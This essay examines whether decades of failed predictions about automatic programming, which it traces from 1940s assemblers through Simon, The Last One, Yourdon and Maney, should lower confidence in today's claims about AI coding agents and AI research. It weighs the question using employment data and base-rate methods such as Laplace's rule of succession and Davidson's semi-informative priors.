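# Whether past failures of automatic-programming forecasts should discount current AI coding predictions

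## The argument from past failures and the terms it uses

In automatic programming, a machine writes a computer program from a statement of what the program should do. People have predicted its arrival since the 1950s, often adding that programmers would then have little left to do, but the profession has grown. Now that AI systems write usable code, many people are making the prediction again, and some extend it to AI research itself. Sceptics respond with the argument from past failures, which holds that the long record of disappointment is a reason to believe the new predictions less. Whether the argument is good depends on what several loosely used terms mean.

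### Programs, specifications and forecasts

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. The processor responds only to numeric codes, which programmers wrote by hand in the earliest years. Today they write in a programming language such as C or Java, whose statements look like a mixture of algebra and English, and a program called a compiler translates the statements into the codes. A programmer who writes an instruction to multiply a price by a quantity no longer has to specify where the two numbers are stored in memory, because the compiler determines that.

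A specification states what a program must do, but not how the program does it. A formal specification uses a language with exact rules, so that each sentence has one meaning and a machine can, at least in principle, check a program against it. An informal specification uses ordinary words and leaves things unsaid. "Sort the customers by name" is informal. A formal version has to require that the output contain exactly the customers in the input, with their names in the chosen order. It also has to define that order, including whether to sort by surname or first name, where accented letters go, and what to do when two customers share a name. Most people who want the sorted list have never thought about these questions, but they would still call some of the answers wrong.

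What counts as a program rather than a specification has changed over time. In *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise*, Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues (2023) point out that Fortran and Cobol, two of the first high-level languages, sounded like specification languages to people who were used to writing binary addresses. The compiler seemed to be writing the program for them. They quote the software engineer David Parnas, who wrote in 1985 that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers already had.

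A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text and code, that produces either one in response to instructions. A coding agent is a language model that can also read files, run programs and tests, and revise its own code over many steps. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) contrasts agents with earlier coding assistants, which suggested lines or completed single functions. A developer can now set one agent to fix a bug while another builds a new feature and a third checks the existing code.

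The remaining terms come from forecasting. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, or predictions of a given kind have come true. It is calculated from a reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares the new one. A discount is the amount by which the forecaster lowers a forecast because earlier forecasts of its kind failed. Suppose someone gives a prediction a 60% chance based only on what current systems can do, then lowers it to 40% after recalling how similar predictions turned out. The discount is 20 percentage points. Its size depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Predictions that programmers would disappear have a base rate of about zero so far, while predictions that a machine would take over some step programmers did by hand, a class that includes the compiler, have come true much more often.

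### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Since the 1950s people have repeatedly predicted that machines would soon produce programs from a statement of what was wanted, and that programmers would no longer be necessary.
2. Those predictions failed.
3. Today's predictions about AI and software are of the same kind.
4. Therefore a forecaster should give today's predictions a lower probability than the technical evidence alone would suggest.

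A person can accept the argument's conclusion and still think today's predictions will probably come true, though with less confidence than before.

Mohammadi and colleagues, most of them at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, give the clearest scholarly statement of this reasoning. They report that new technologies, from the compilers of the 1950s through the logic programming of the 1980s to the reusable components of the 1990s, had broadly the same result, changing how programmers worked without removing the need for them. They compare this history to Norman Rockwell's 1947 painting *The Outing*, in which a family sets off for the lake excited and comes home subdued, while the grandmother wears the same expression both ways. They write that her scepticism has so far been "the more rational attitude", since most past trends brought modest, incremental change where enthusiasts had expected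 a transformation.

They do not claim that she must be right again. They leave open whether AI code generation is another fad or a real departure, and offer a consideration on each side. They note that some leading universities had already changed how they teach programming, which may suggest that the excitement has some basis. But they also regard building a large system as a different activity from writing the small programs that students write, so success in the classroom need not carry over to industry.

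The paper is a short opinion piece, and it supports the premises less firmly than its title may suggest. The authors quote nobody who made the prediction in the 1950s. For the personal computer, they find only a "subtle suggestion" that professional programmers had become unnecessary, which they infer from the idea that anyone who could afford a machine could program it. They do not count the predictions, cite deadlines that passed, or list the predictions that came true. A forecaster should take the pattern seriously but cannot calculate a base rate from it.

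The second premise has another difficulty, illustrated by Parnas's remark. In one sense the early predictions came true, because compilers took over work that everyone had called programming. People then stopped calling that work programming and used the word for whatever was left. A sceptic can say this explains why the profession survives, since programmers move up to the next level each time. An optimist can answer that the record looks worse than it was because the successes were no longer counted. Both readings are reasonable, but the sceptic is talking about whether programmers remain and the optimist about whether machines do the work.

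Most of the present dispute, though, is about the third premise. Compilers and the logic-programming systems of the 1980s needed their input in a language with exact rules. Somebody had to settle every detail in that language, and whoever did so was in effect a programmer. A language model accepts an informal specification. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, in an essay against the idea that AI will replace programmers, grants that someone with no training can now seemingly describe what they want in plain English and get back a useful prototype. If the earlier systems failed because they required exactness, then language models belong in a different reference class, and the third premise is false.

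This is the optimist's best reply, but a system can accept an informal specification and still build the wrong thing. Mohammadi and colleagues describe two gaps it has to cross, one between what users mean and what they write, and another between what they write and how the model interprets it. Their remark about Fortran also counts against the reply, since Fortran's early users had the same impression that they were merely stating what they wanted. Defending the reply requires experiments showing that language models fill in the unsaid parts as the user would have wished, and reliably enough that nobody with a programmer's skills has to check.

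The tools' progress since 2023 also matters. That year, Mohammadi and colleagues thought AI code generation might remain limited to small-scale development. In September 2026, agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. The research nonprofit METR tracks this measure and updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, puts the best models' time horizon at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.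 Results on everyday work are far less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI.

### Three predictions that people run together

"AI will write the software" can mean at least three things, and the record of past failures bears on each of them differently.

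The task claim is the prediction that AI can write working code for a task someone has described. For example, Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. He derived the figure from Anthropic's internal index of model capability. Naam reproduces the estimate to dispute it, arguing that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, favour clear-cut problems over the messy ones people meet at work. By Naam's reckoning, task lengths estimated this way at 80% success are 33 times longer than those agents manage at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. The two men disagree about the size of the tasks, but neither doubts that agents can write working code.

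The replacement claim is the prediction that software will be produced with far fewer programmers, or none. Matt Welsh put it bluntly in his 2023 article "The End of Programming", comparing most computer scientists to dinosaurs waiting for the meteor. Forecasts from consultancies tend to be more careful. IT-Online's *Top strategic technology trends in software engineering* (2026) reports Gartner's prediction that custom applications built on AI-native platforms will make up 40% of companies' application portfolios by 2030, up from 2% in 2025. Some of those platforms let people without deep technical skill create software, so the forecast points partly towards replacement. Others are for professional developers who direct agents, so the forecast could prove right even if the number of programmers rose.

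The research claim is the prediction that AI can carry out AI research, including choosing the work and judging it. In one version of this claim, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can do the work of an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

A person can consistently accept one of these claims and doubt another. O'Reilly accepts that AI will write much of the code but rejects the replacement claim because he expects demand for software to grow. The number of programmers the world needs is roughly the amount of software people want divided by the amount one programmer can produce. If AI makes each programmer ten times as productive and the opportunities for useful software grow twentyfold, the world needs twice as many programmers. The twentyfold figure is his supposition,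 and a fivefold rise would instead halve the profession. He argues from history that cheaper software has repeatedly led people to want more of it, and that employment begins to fall only once demand is satisfied. This reasoning fails if AI can do every task unsupervised, because then no amount of demand creates work for programmers. The task claim therefore implies the replacement claim in its most extreme form, but not in the forms for which there is evidence today.

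Mohammadi and colleagues recount that Daniel Yellin made a similar division in "The Premature Obituary of Programming", his reply to Welsh. He expected AI to raise productivity in software development and so make up for a shortage of programmers. He also argued that the method is worthwhile only where writing the specification is much easier than writing the program.

Doubts about the research claim, by contrast, concern judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded in October at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Someone had already decided that all these tasks were worth doing. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems,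 a task with no answer key, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a position between the two claims in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says that AI is speeding up his company's research, and he relays METR's conclusion that it cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Outsiders can only partly check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

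Someone could also believe the research claim and doubt the replacement claim. Many AI experiments produce a number, such as a benchmark score, that an agent can use to test thousands of variations. A hospital that wants a new billing system has no such number and must rely on its staff to recognise a wrong system when they see it.

The history that Mohammadi and colleagues tell is mostly about the replacement claim, and programmers were still necessary after every wave. The record on the task claim is mixed because of the compiler. The history contains no cases of the research claim, since none of the technologies they discuss came with a promise that machines would choose research questions and judge the answers. Anyone who wants to discount that prediction therefore has to rely on the history of commercial software and explain why it should apply.

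## What was predicted about automatic programming, and what happened

Read in full, several of the predictions concern something other than the end of programming, and a few were right. Most retellings reduce each prediction to a phrase, which obscures this.

### From paper tape to Herbert Simon

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) describes a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn, the oldest on automatic programming that Parnas knew of. Gorn worked at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army site, when programmers punched the holes in paper tape themselves. He concluded that automatic programming was feasible. In his system, the programmer would write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the right holes. Programmers now call such a system an assembler and no longer consider it automatic programming.

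By the late 1950s the term "automatic programming" covered compilers. Backus (1958), who had led the team that built Fortran, wrote in *Automatic Programming* that the new techniques aimed to make it easy to get a job done on a computer. They would give people a natural and concise language for stating the process they had in mind, and a means of making the machine carry it out. He proposed judging such a system by how easy it was to write programs for and how fast it ran them. Users would still have to describe a process step by step, and the aim did not require eliminating programmers.

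The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2003), in *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over*, writes that people originally intended Fortran and Cobol to eliminate the need for skilled programmers altogether. The committee that designed Cobol in 1959 and 1960 stated more modest aims. According to Gorelik (2026), in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, a blog post by a computer science teacher, the members agreed that more people should be able to program. They wanted a language close to English that would suit beginners, even if that made it less powerful. Gorelik observes that managers never took to writing Cobol, but many people who would not have called themselves programmers ended up writing something. To a fair extent, the committee got the larger and less expert body of programmers it had hoped for.

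Sceptics like to quote two sentences by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In one, from the 1960s, he wrote that programming as an occupation was far more likely to become extinct than all-powerful, and that computers would increasingly program themselves. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, quoted this in 2025, with some words left out, when arguing that it is harmful to discourage people from learning to code. The software developer Willison reproduces Ng's comment on his blog. Simon was clearly sympathetic to the idea that machines would take over programming. But as Ng quotes it, the sentence gives no date and only compares two extremes, and someone could think extinction more likely than domination without expecting either.

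Simon's other statement, that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original texts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes the surrounding passage. Simon was describing what would be technologically possible. For economic reasons, he expected people to keep the work in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. He also expected them to spend more of their time maintaining the system that did the rest.

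Comparative advantage is the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better outright. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, gives the example of someone who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work. It may still be more efficient for the colleague to do all the secretarial work, if the first person's lead in management is larger. By the same reasoning, people could still be employed even if machines were capable of every job. Simon therefore claimed that machines would be able to do every job, but rejected the claim that they would replace people in work in general. The essay's twenty-year date has not held up, but Langlois thinks its predictions about how people and machines would divide the work have held up remarkably well.

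Simon was still confident after the date had passed. *Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983) reports that he told a business club in 1983 that he could see no discernible limits to what computers could be programmed to do. He expected them to spread faster in white-collar than in blue-collar work, because AI researchers had found a college professor easier to automate than a bulldozer operator. He conceded that people had exaggerated the rate of change a little in the short run, but he was talking about robots, which still needed better senses and arms. Staples reports nothing from him about programmers' jobs, so the talk is not evidence that he had renewed or withdrawn his earlier remark about them.

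Researchers at SRI, a Californian research institute, made the task claim about programming specifically. In *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, they observed that assemblers and compilers had been taking over tasks from people, but programmers still had to design algorithms, the step-by-step methods that a program follows. They thought it inevitable that computers would eventually design algorithms too.

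### Programs without programmers

In the early 1980s, the promise of automatic programming appeared on products. James Martin's book *Application Development Without Programmers* came out in 1981, according to Gorelik. Willison's *Application development without programmers* (2025) dates it to 1982 and quotes part of the preface, which is milder than the title. Martin wrote that computers had become cheaper than people, and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work at least partly without them. This prediction about the ratio of programmers to computers is consistent with a household that has two laptops, four phones and no programmer. It is also consistent with the number of programmers rising every year, provided that the number of computers rises faster.

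In 1981, a small British company released The Last One, which generated programs in Basic, a simple programming language, from options that users chose in menus. Its creator said it was called that because nobody would need to write another program after it. Gorelik reports that demand for programmers' work instead rose throughout the 1980s.

Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It planned to spend about ¥57 billion over ten years on machines that would reason using logic and communicate in something close to natural language. Ordinary computers overtook the specialised ones before the decade ended, and Gorelik notes that people now generally regard the project as a commercial failure. Mohammadi and colleagues count it among the decade's threats to programmers' job security. They add that researchers in a related effort, which stored programming knowledge in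 a form that software could use, first aimed to replace programmers but by the end of the decade aimed only to assist them.

In September 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv ran an article whose headline called programming a profession with no future. Gorelik, who kept the clipping, translates the remarks of Ezra Ben-Kochav, a specialist quoted in it. Ben-Kochav said that programming made up a shrinking part of computer systems and that new tools, including application generators, halved the time a project took. He also cited American studies that found fewer students were choosing computer science, which he attributed to falling demand for people in the field.

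In his 1991 book *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, Ed Yourdon forecast massive unemployment among American programmers by the end of the decade. He expected foreign programmers to outcompete them, as Japanese carmakers had outcompeted Detroit. He expressly ruled out fifth-generation computers and users who wrote their own programs as causes, yet the book often appears in lists of failed automation forecasts. According to a *Communications of the ACM* article with the same title, the late 1990s instead brought a considerable shortage of programmers, partly because so much old software needed repair before the year 2000.

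A more recent forecast, by the journalist Kevin Maney, is unusual in giving a date. *Do We Really Need to Learn to Code* (2014) reports his prediction that by 2030 people will not program at all and will instead tell their machines what they want. The director of MUSE, a US Defense Department project on building and repairing software automatically, had told Maney that if the project succeeded, someone who knew nothing about programming languages would be able to program a computer.

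| Who and when | The claim | Deadline | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First compilers, 1958 | People state a process in a "natural and concise" language and the machine carries it out | None | Task | Came true |
| Cobol committee, 1959–60 | "More people should be able to program" | None | Task | Partly true: more people programmed, but managers did not |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Task, and research by implication | Failed |
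| Herbert Simon, 1960s | The programming occupation is likelier to "become extinct" than to become "all-powerful" | None | Replacement | No extinction so far |
| SRI researchers, undated | The design of algorithms will pass to computers | "Eventually" | Task | Came true with coding agents |
| The Last One, 1981 | "The last human-produced program that needs to be written" | None | Replacement | Failed |
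| James Martin, 1981 or 1982 | Most computers will work "at least in part without programmers" | None | Replacement, in a very weak form | Came true |
| Fifth Generation project, 1982 | Machines that reason in logic and use near-natural language | 1992 | None of the three | Commercial failure |
| Ezra Ben-Kochav in Maariv, 1987 | Programming is a shrinking part of systems; in the headline, a profession with no future | None | Replacement | The profession grew |
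| Ed Yourdon, 1991 | "Massive unemployment" among American programmers | 2000 | Replacement, by foreign programmers | Failed |
| Kevin Maney, 2014 | Nobody will program | 2030 | Replacement | Not yet due |

### What survives a closer count

Only four of the eleven entries have a date. Three of those dates have passed, and all three predictions failed, but none of the three set a date for machines to make programming unnecessary. Simon was writing about work of every kind and expected people to go on working. The Japanese ministry wanted a new type of computer, and Yourdon was worried about competition from abroad. The fourth entry, Maney's, predicts that machines will have made programming unnecessary by 2030.

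Two other forecasts gave no exact date, but enough time has passed to count both against the replacement claim. Goff, in *The Extinction of the Programming Species*, wrote in 2004 that programmers everywhere would go the way of the blacksmith "in relatively short order". He said that neither visas nor outsourcing would be the cause, so he cannot use Yourdon's excuse, and more than twenty years is longer than "short order" would normally mean. Mcafee (2017), in *Soon, The Only Tech Jobs Will Be Design Or Data*, passed on a friend's forecast that application development would very soon consist of two jobs, one in designing how users interact with the software and the other in data science. Nine years later, companies still employ software developers.

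The creator of The Last One had a product to sell, so his slogan is poor evidence of what informed people believed in 1981. It should carry almost no weight in estimating how often researchers are wrong, but more in deciding how far to trust the companies that now sell coding agents. Some researchers of the period were much more modest. Charles Rich and Richard Waters, who worked at MIT from the mid-1970s on one of the most serious attempts to automate programming, called their system the Programmer's Apprentice. They meant it to handle routine details while a person made the larger decisions and checked its work.

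Eight entries remain after excluding Yourdon (wrong cause), the Fifth Generation project (no claim about programmers) and Maney (not yet due). Four fall under the task claim. Two of these came true, the Cobol committee's came partly true, and Simon's did not come true by its date. The other four fall under the replacement claim, and only Martin's came true, because he predicted so little. No entry is specifically about the research claim. Simon's "any work" would include research, and the mathematician I. J. Good gave dates for machines that design better machines, but neither man was writing about software tools.

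Eight cases are too few to support a percentage, and another compiler would have chosen different ones. The task claim also looks better than it should because the predictions lack dates. A prediction without a deadline can come true but can never fail, so the SRI researchers deserve credit for predicting the direction of progress but not its timing. Anyone who read them and expected a working system within a few years would have been badly disappointed.

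### Renamed successes and lists made in hindsight

The record is also flawed because the meaning of "automatic programming" kept changing, as Parnas summed up in his remark about a euphemism. Each time engineers delivered what people called automatic programming, people began using the term for something harder. Parnas thought it obvious that automatic programming was feasible in this sense, but he objected to exaggerated claims about it, particularly that it would produce reliable software for missile defence.

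This is a serious problem for anyone calculating a base rate. Suppose engineers promise ten kinds of automatic programming and deliver six, and everyone then stops calling those six automatic programming. Someone who later searches for promises of automatic programming will find only the other four and report that all of them failed.

People who compile lists of past predictions already know how the predictions turned out. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* dates Simon's "any work" sentence to 1965, gives 1985 as the predicted date, and has a heading for why the prediction "is considered incorrect". It takes the sentence from a later book and omits what Simon said about comparative advantage. Gorelik also dates the sentence to 1965 and treats programming as part of "any work". Muehlhauser found that people commonly exaggerate the hype of those years. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted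 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it.

Collections of famous predictions mostly sample the boldest people of each decade and rarely include cautious ones. In 1965 the industry analyst Willis Ware wrote that no improvement in programming languages would shorten the thinking and analysis that programming involves. He was right about the languages that followed, so there is little reason to include his prediction in a list of errors. In a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser cites, 42% of computer scientists working in or near AI thought human-level machines were more than fifty years away.

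Failures can also be forgotten, which creates some bias in the other direction. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how government agencies in the 1990s set up repositories of free software components, amid wild claims about how little new code anyone would have to write, but no one used them. Few people now remember those repositories, and many commercial products must have failed without leaving behind any claims that people still quote. It is hard to say how many such cases there were.

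These biases matter much less for the strong replacement claim. If programmers had disappeared, employers and governments would have noticed, so even selectively compiled lists could not have left it out. The sceptic's record is therefore fairly secure on replacement, but it is unreliable on the task claim because successes, such as compilers, are the entries most likely to be missing.

### The job that shrank and the job that grew

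The failed replacement predictions were often right about one part of the work. According to Ensmenger, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann divided programming between a planner and a coder in the standard textbooks of the late 1940s. The planner, usually a scientist or engineer, analysed the problem and designed the algorithm. The coder wrote out the steps in a form the machine could read. On the ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, almost all the coders were women, and their superiors regarded the work as clerical.

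The division did not last. Coders often had to go back to the mathematics to finish their part, and some scientists ended up leaving every stage to them. Employers gradually stopped distinguishing the two jobs and used "programmer" for both. So the first coding job to disappear did so because it could not be separated from planning. Compilers then took over much of the transcription, which freed programmers to spend more time on design. Ware estimated that analysing and defining the problem took at least half the hours in a project.

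According to Ensmenger, there were no computer programmers in 1945. By 1967 the United States had at least 100,000, and industry observers saw an immediate need for 50,000 more. Fortran and Cobol, which were supposed to make skilled programmers unnecessary, came into use during this period.

Later American figures, which Gorelik takes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, show the same split. The bureau distinguishes computer programmers, who write code to someone else's design, from software developers, who design and build software. In 2000 there were about 700,000 of each. By 2019 the number of programmers had fallen by nearly 40%, to 425,000, while the number of developers had risen to 1.71 million. The combined total grew from about 1.4 million to 2.1 million, so a prediction in 2000 that software jobs would end would have been badly wrong, even though a prediction that fewer people would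 earn a living by coding other people's designs would have been right.

Gorelik concludes that each wave of tools automated a chore and left people to decide what the program should do. The figures are consistent with this conclusion but do not establish it. Employers may have given the same people a new title, or sent the narrower work abroad as Yourdon expected, and either would lower the count of programmers without any automation. The figures for 2024 are even harder to interpret. They show 121,200 programmers, which Fortune reported as the lowest number since 1980, and about 1.7 million developers. The combined total is lower than in 2019, but the bureau changed its classification in between, so the apparent fall may be an artefact. Gorelik's description of a line that "never stopped climbing" is well supported up to 2019 but uncertain after that.

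## How far a record of failures should lower a forecast

No wave of automatic programming has yet done away with programmers, so the past success rate is zero. A forecaster should not use that rate as the chance that the current wave will succeed, because the same reasoning would have ruled out every invention before it existed. Probability theory offers several ways to count failures against a prediction without making it impossible. They give different answers mainly because they assume different chances of success before anyone had tried.

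### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. The philosopher of science Norton recounts that Laplace put the beginning of history five thousand years back, about 1.8 million days, and turned the unbroken run into a wager on the next sunrise. His rule treats each day as a trial. Every trial has the same chance of success, nobody knows what that chance is, and at the outset every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n trials with s successes, the probability of success on the next trial is

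(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes, it is 1/(n + 2).

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* illustrates the formula with billiard balls. A player rolls one ball along a table so that it is equally likely to stop anywhere, and its position represents the unknown chance of success. The player then rolls six more balls in the same way, counting each as a success if it stops to the left of the first. If all six stop to the right, the seven balls divide the table into eight gaps. For someone who has not measured the gaps, an eighth ball is equally likely to land in any of them. Only the leftmost gap would make it a success, so its chance is 1 in 8.

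Suppose a forecaster sorts the history of automatic programming into six waves: compilers, Cobol, program synthesis, application generators, logic programming and reusable components. None of them removed the need for programmers, so Laplace's rule gives the seventh wave, language models, a 1/8 chance (12.5%) of doing so. Another forecaster might divide the same history into four waves, which would give 17%, or ten, which would give 8%.

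The rule gives the task claim a much higher probability, because two of its four older predictions came true and a third, the Cobol committee's, partly did. Counting Cobol as a failure gives (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 50%, and counting it as a success gives 67%. Four cases are too few to trust either figure much, but applying the 12.5% to the task claim would mean using the wrong record.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (*Statistical Science*, 2024) discusses an odd consequence of Laplace's formula. After n failures, the chance that the next m trials will all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which shrinks towards zero as m grows. The formula therefore makes eventual success certain, however long the record of failure. A forecaster who thinks that software may always need programmers has to give that possibility some probability from the start.

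### Why the starting point matters more than the failures

Laplace's formula gives a probability of 1/2 when there have been no trials. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, regards this as the formula's main fault. He wanted to estimate when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. If the people at the 1956 Dartmouth College conference, where the field of AI began, had applied Laplace's rule to calendar years, they would have expected a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly.

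Davidson gives other examples in a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, including that the rule would have given the London skyscraper known as the Gherkin a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects to the rule's assumption that all values of the unknown chance are equally plausible. On that assumption, a chance between 0 and 0.0001 is no more plausible than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Yet many processes succeed only rarely, and few have any reason to succeed almost exactly 34.56% of the time.

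Davidson keeps Laplace's structure but lets the forecaster choose two numbers. One is the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success on the first attempt. The other is the number of virtual successes, v, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds that belief. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

v / (v/f + n)

The formula works as if the forecaster had already seen v successes in v/f imagined trials, which gives a starting chance of f. Each real failure then adds one trial and no successes. Laplace's rule is the case of one imagined success in two imagined trials, with f = 1/2 and v = 1.

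A cautious forecaster might have thought, before the first wave, that any given wave had a 1 in 20 chance of making programmers unnecessary. With v = 1, six failures lower that chance from 5% to 3.8% (1/26). The same failures lower the chance from 50% to 12.5% for a more optimistic forecaster who follows Laplace. The discount is 37.5 percentage points for the optimist and just over 1 point for the cautious forecaster.

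The failures should lower the optimist's forecast more than the cautious forecaster's, because only the optimist had thought them unlikely. Before the first wave, the optimist would have given six straight failures a probability of 1/7 (about 14%), so seeing them is a strong reason to revise the forecast. The cautious forecaster would have given them a probability of 76% and has therefore learned little from them.

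This should make people careful about citing the record. If someone gives the replacement claim a 4% chance and cites six failed waves, nearly all of that low figure may come from a belief they would have held without the record. Similarly, in Davidson's model, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 comes mainly from having expected, before research began, that the work would take hundreds or thousands of years.

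The choice of v matters less, within a reasonable range. Davidson considers someone who starts with a 1/100 chance of success per year and then sees 100 years of failure. With v = 1 the chance falls to 1/200, with v = 10 only to 1/110, and with v = 0.1 to 1/1100. He finds the last two updates unreasonable and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. A high v suits a forecaster who can learn from many closely similar cases, which nobody has for either AGI or automatic programming.

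To choose f for a year of AI research, Davidson used four reference classes:

- **Technologies that a scientific field set out to build.** He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years.
- **Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020.** If f were too high, the same method would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs in the next decade.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** These are so rare that he put the yearly chance of AGI below 1/130.
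- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians have settled open ones at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

He calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range for f from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

If the chance of success in the first year is set at 1/300, the failures lower the forecast only slightly. The chance of success is 5.1% for the first sixteen years of AI research and, after 64 years of failure, 4.2% for the sixteen years up to 2036. Under Laplace's rule, it falls from 94% to 20%. After weighing several versions of his model, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8% and found anything from 1% to 18% plausible with other inputs.

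By design, the model does not account for how close AI systems are to the goal. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near general intelligence. That reason for lowering the figures is now much weaker, because the best agents' time horizons have grown so much since then.

### Whether a trial is a wave, a year or a unit of effort

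Davidson's basic calculation counts years, and a forecaster could do the same for automatic programming. Suppose attempts to make programmers unnecessary have failed every year for 70 years. By Laplace's rule, the chance of another failure is 71/72 next year, 72/73 the year after, and so on up to 80/81 in the tenth year. The product of these is 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. This is close to the 12.5% from counting waves only by coincidence, since that figure is the chance that the current wave succeeds, however long it lasts.

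Dividing time into years is arbitrary, and the choice of unit sometimes changes the forecast a lot. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and gives the next decade a 1/3 chance of an earthquake. The other counts ten failed years and gets 10/21, or 48%. They have the same data but began with different assumptions. Before watching the region, the first would have given an earthquake in any given decade a 50% chance, and the second 91%.

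Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is a formula that does not depend on the unit of time. If something has not happened in T years, the chance that it happens in the next t years is t/(T + t). For 70 years of failure and a ten-year forecast, this gives 10/80, or 12.5%, which is close to the result of counting in years.

The start date of the count can change the forecast more. If a forecaster starts only four years ago, arguing that no earlier machine could work from plain English, the same formula gives a 71% chance within ten years. That figure is not credible. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is as aggressive as Laplace's and performs especially badly when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. But the example shows how much the 12.5% depends on starting in the 1950s.

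A more basic objection is that calendar years are not equal trials. Far more people and computing power go into AI in a year now than in 1960, and a reader of Davidson's later post argued that later attempts should have better chances because technology improves. Davidson's report partly addresses this by redefining a trial as a 1% increase in either the total research done so far or the computing power used for the largest system. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research and 15% with computing power, although some of the last increase comes from a later starting date.

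He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so success is almost impossible at first and becomes more likely as they complete more steps. After a few decades, the yearly chance of success in this model was within a factor of two of the simple model's, because neither model contains any information about how many steps remain.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that assuming a constant yearly chance of success can lead to errors in the other direction. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that progress usually consists of many small advances, so a project's duration is more predictable than if each year were a lottery draw. If researchers have taken decades to get halfway, they are very unlikely to finish in the next five years. He put human-level AI at least a century away. His argument is sound if someone can tell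 when a project is halfway done. Hanson relied on experienced AI researchers to judge that, and he expected nearly all of them to say that the goal was not close.

### When the failures share a cause

Laplace's rule and Davidson's version of it treat trials as independent once the chance of success is fixed, like tosses of a bent coin. Historical failures are seldom independent in this way. A runner might drop out of six races in one season because of the same torn ligament. The six results would contain little more information about her ability than one would. If a forecaster counts them as one failed trial, Laplace's rule gives the runner a 1/3 chance of finishing the next race instead of 1/8. If only four of the six had the same cause, those four would count as one trial and the other two separately, which makes three trials and a chance of 1/5.

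The forecast for the seventh race should depend mainly on whether the runner's ligament has healed. If it has, the six earlier results are almost irrelevant, and the forecaster should return to something near the starting chance. If it has not, the runner will very probably drop out again, and 1/3 is much too high.

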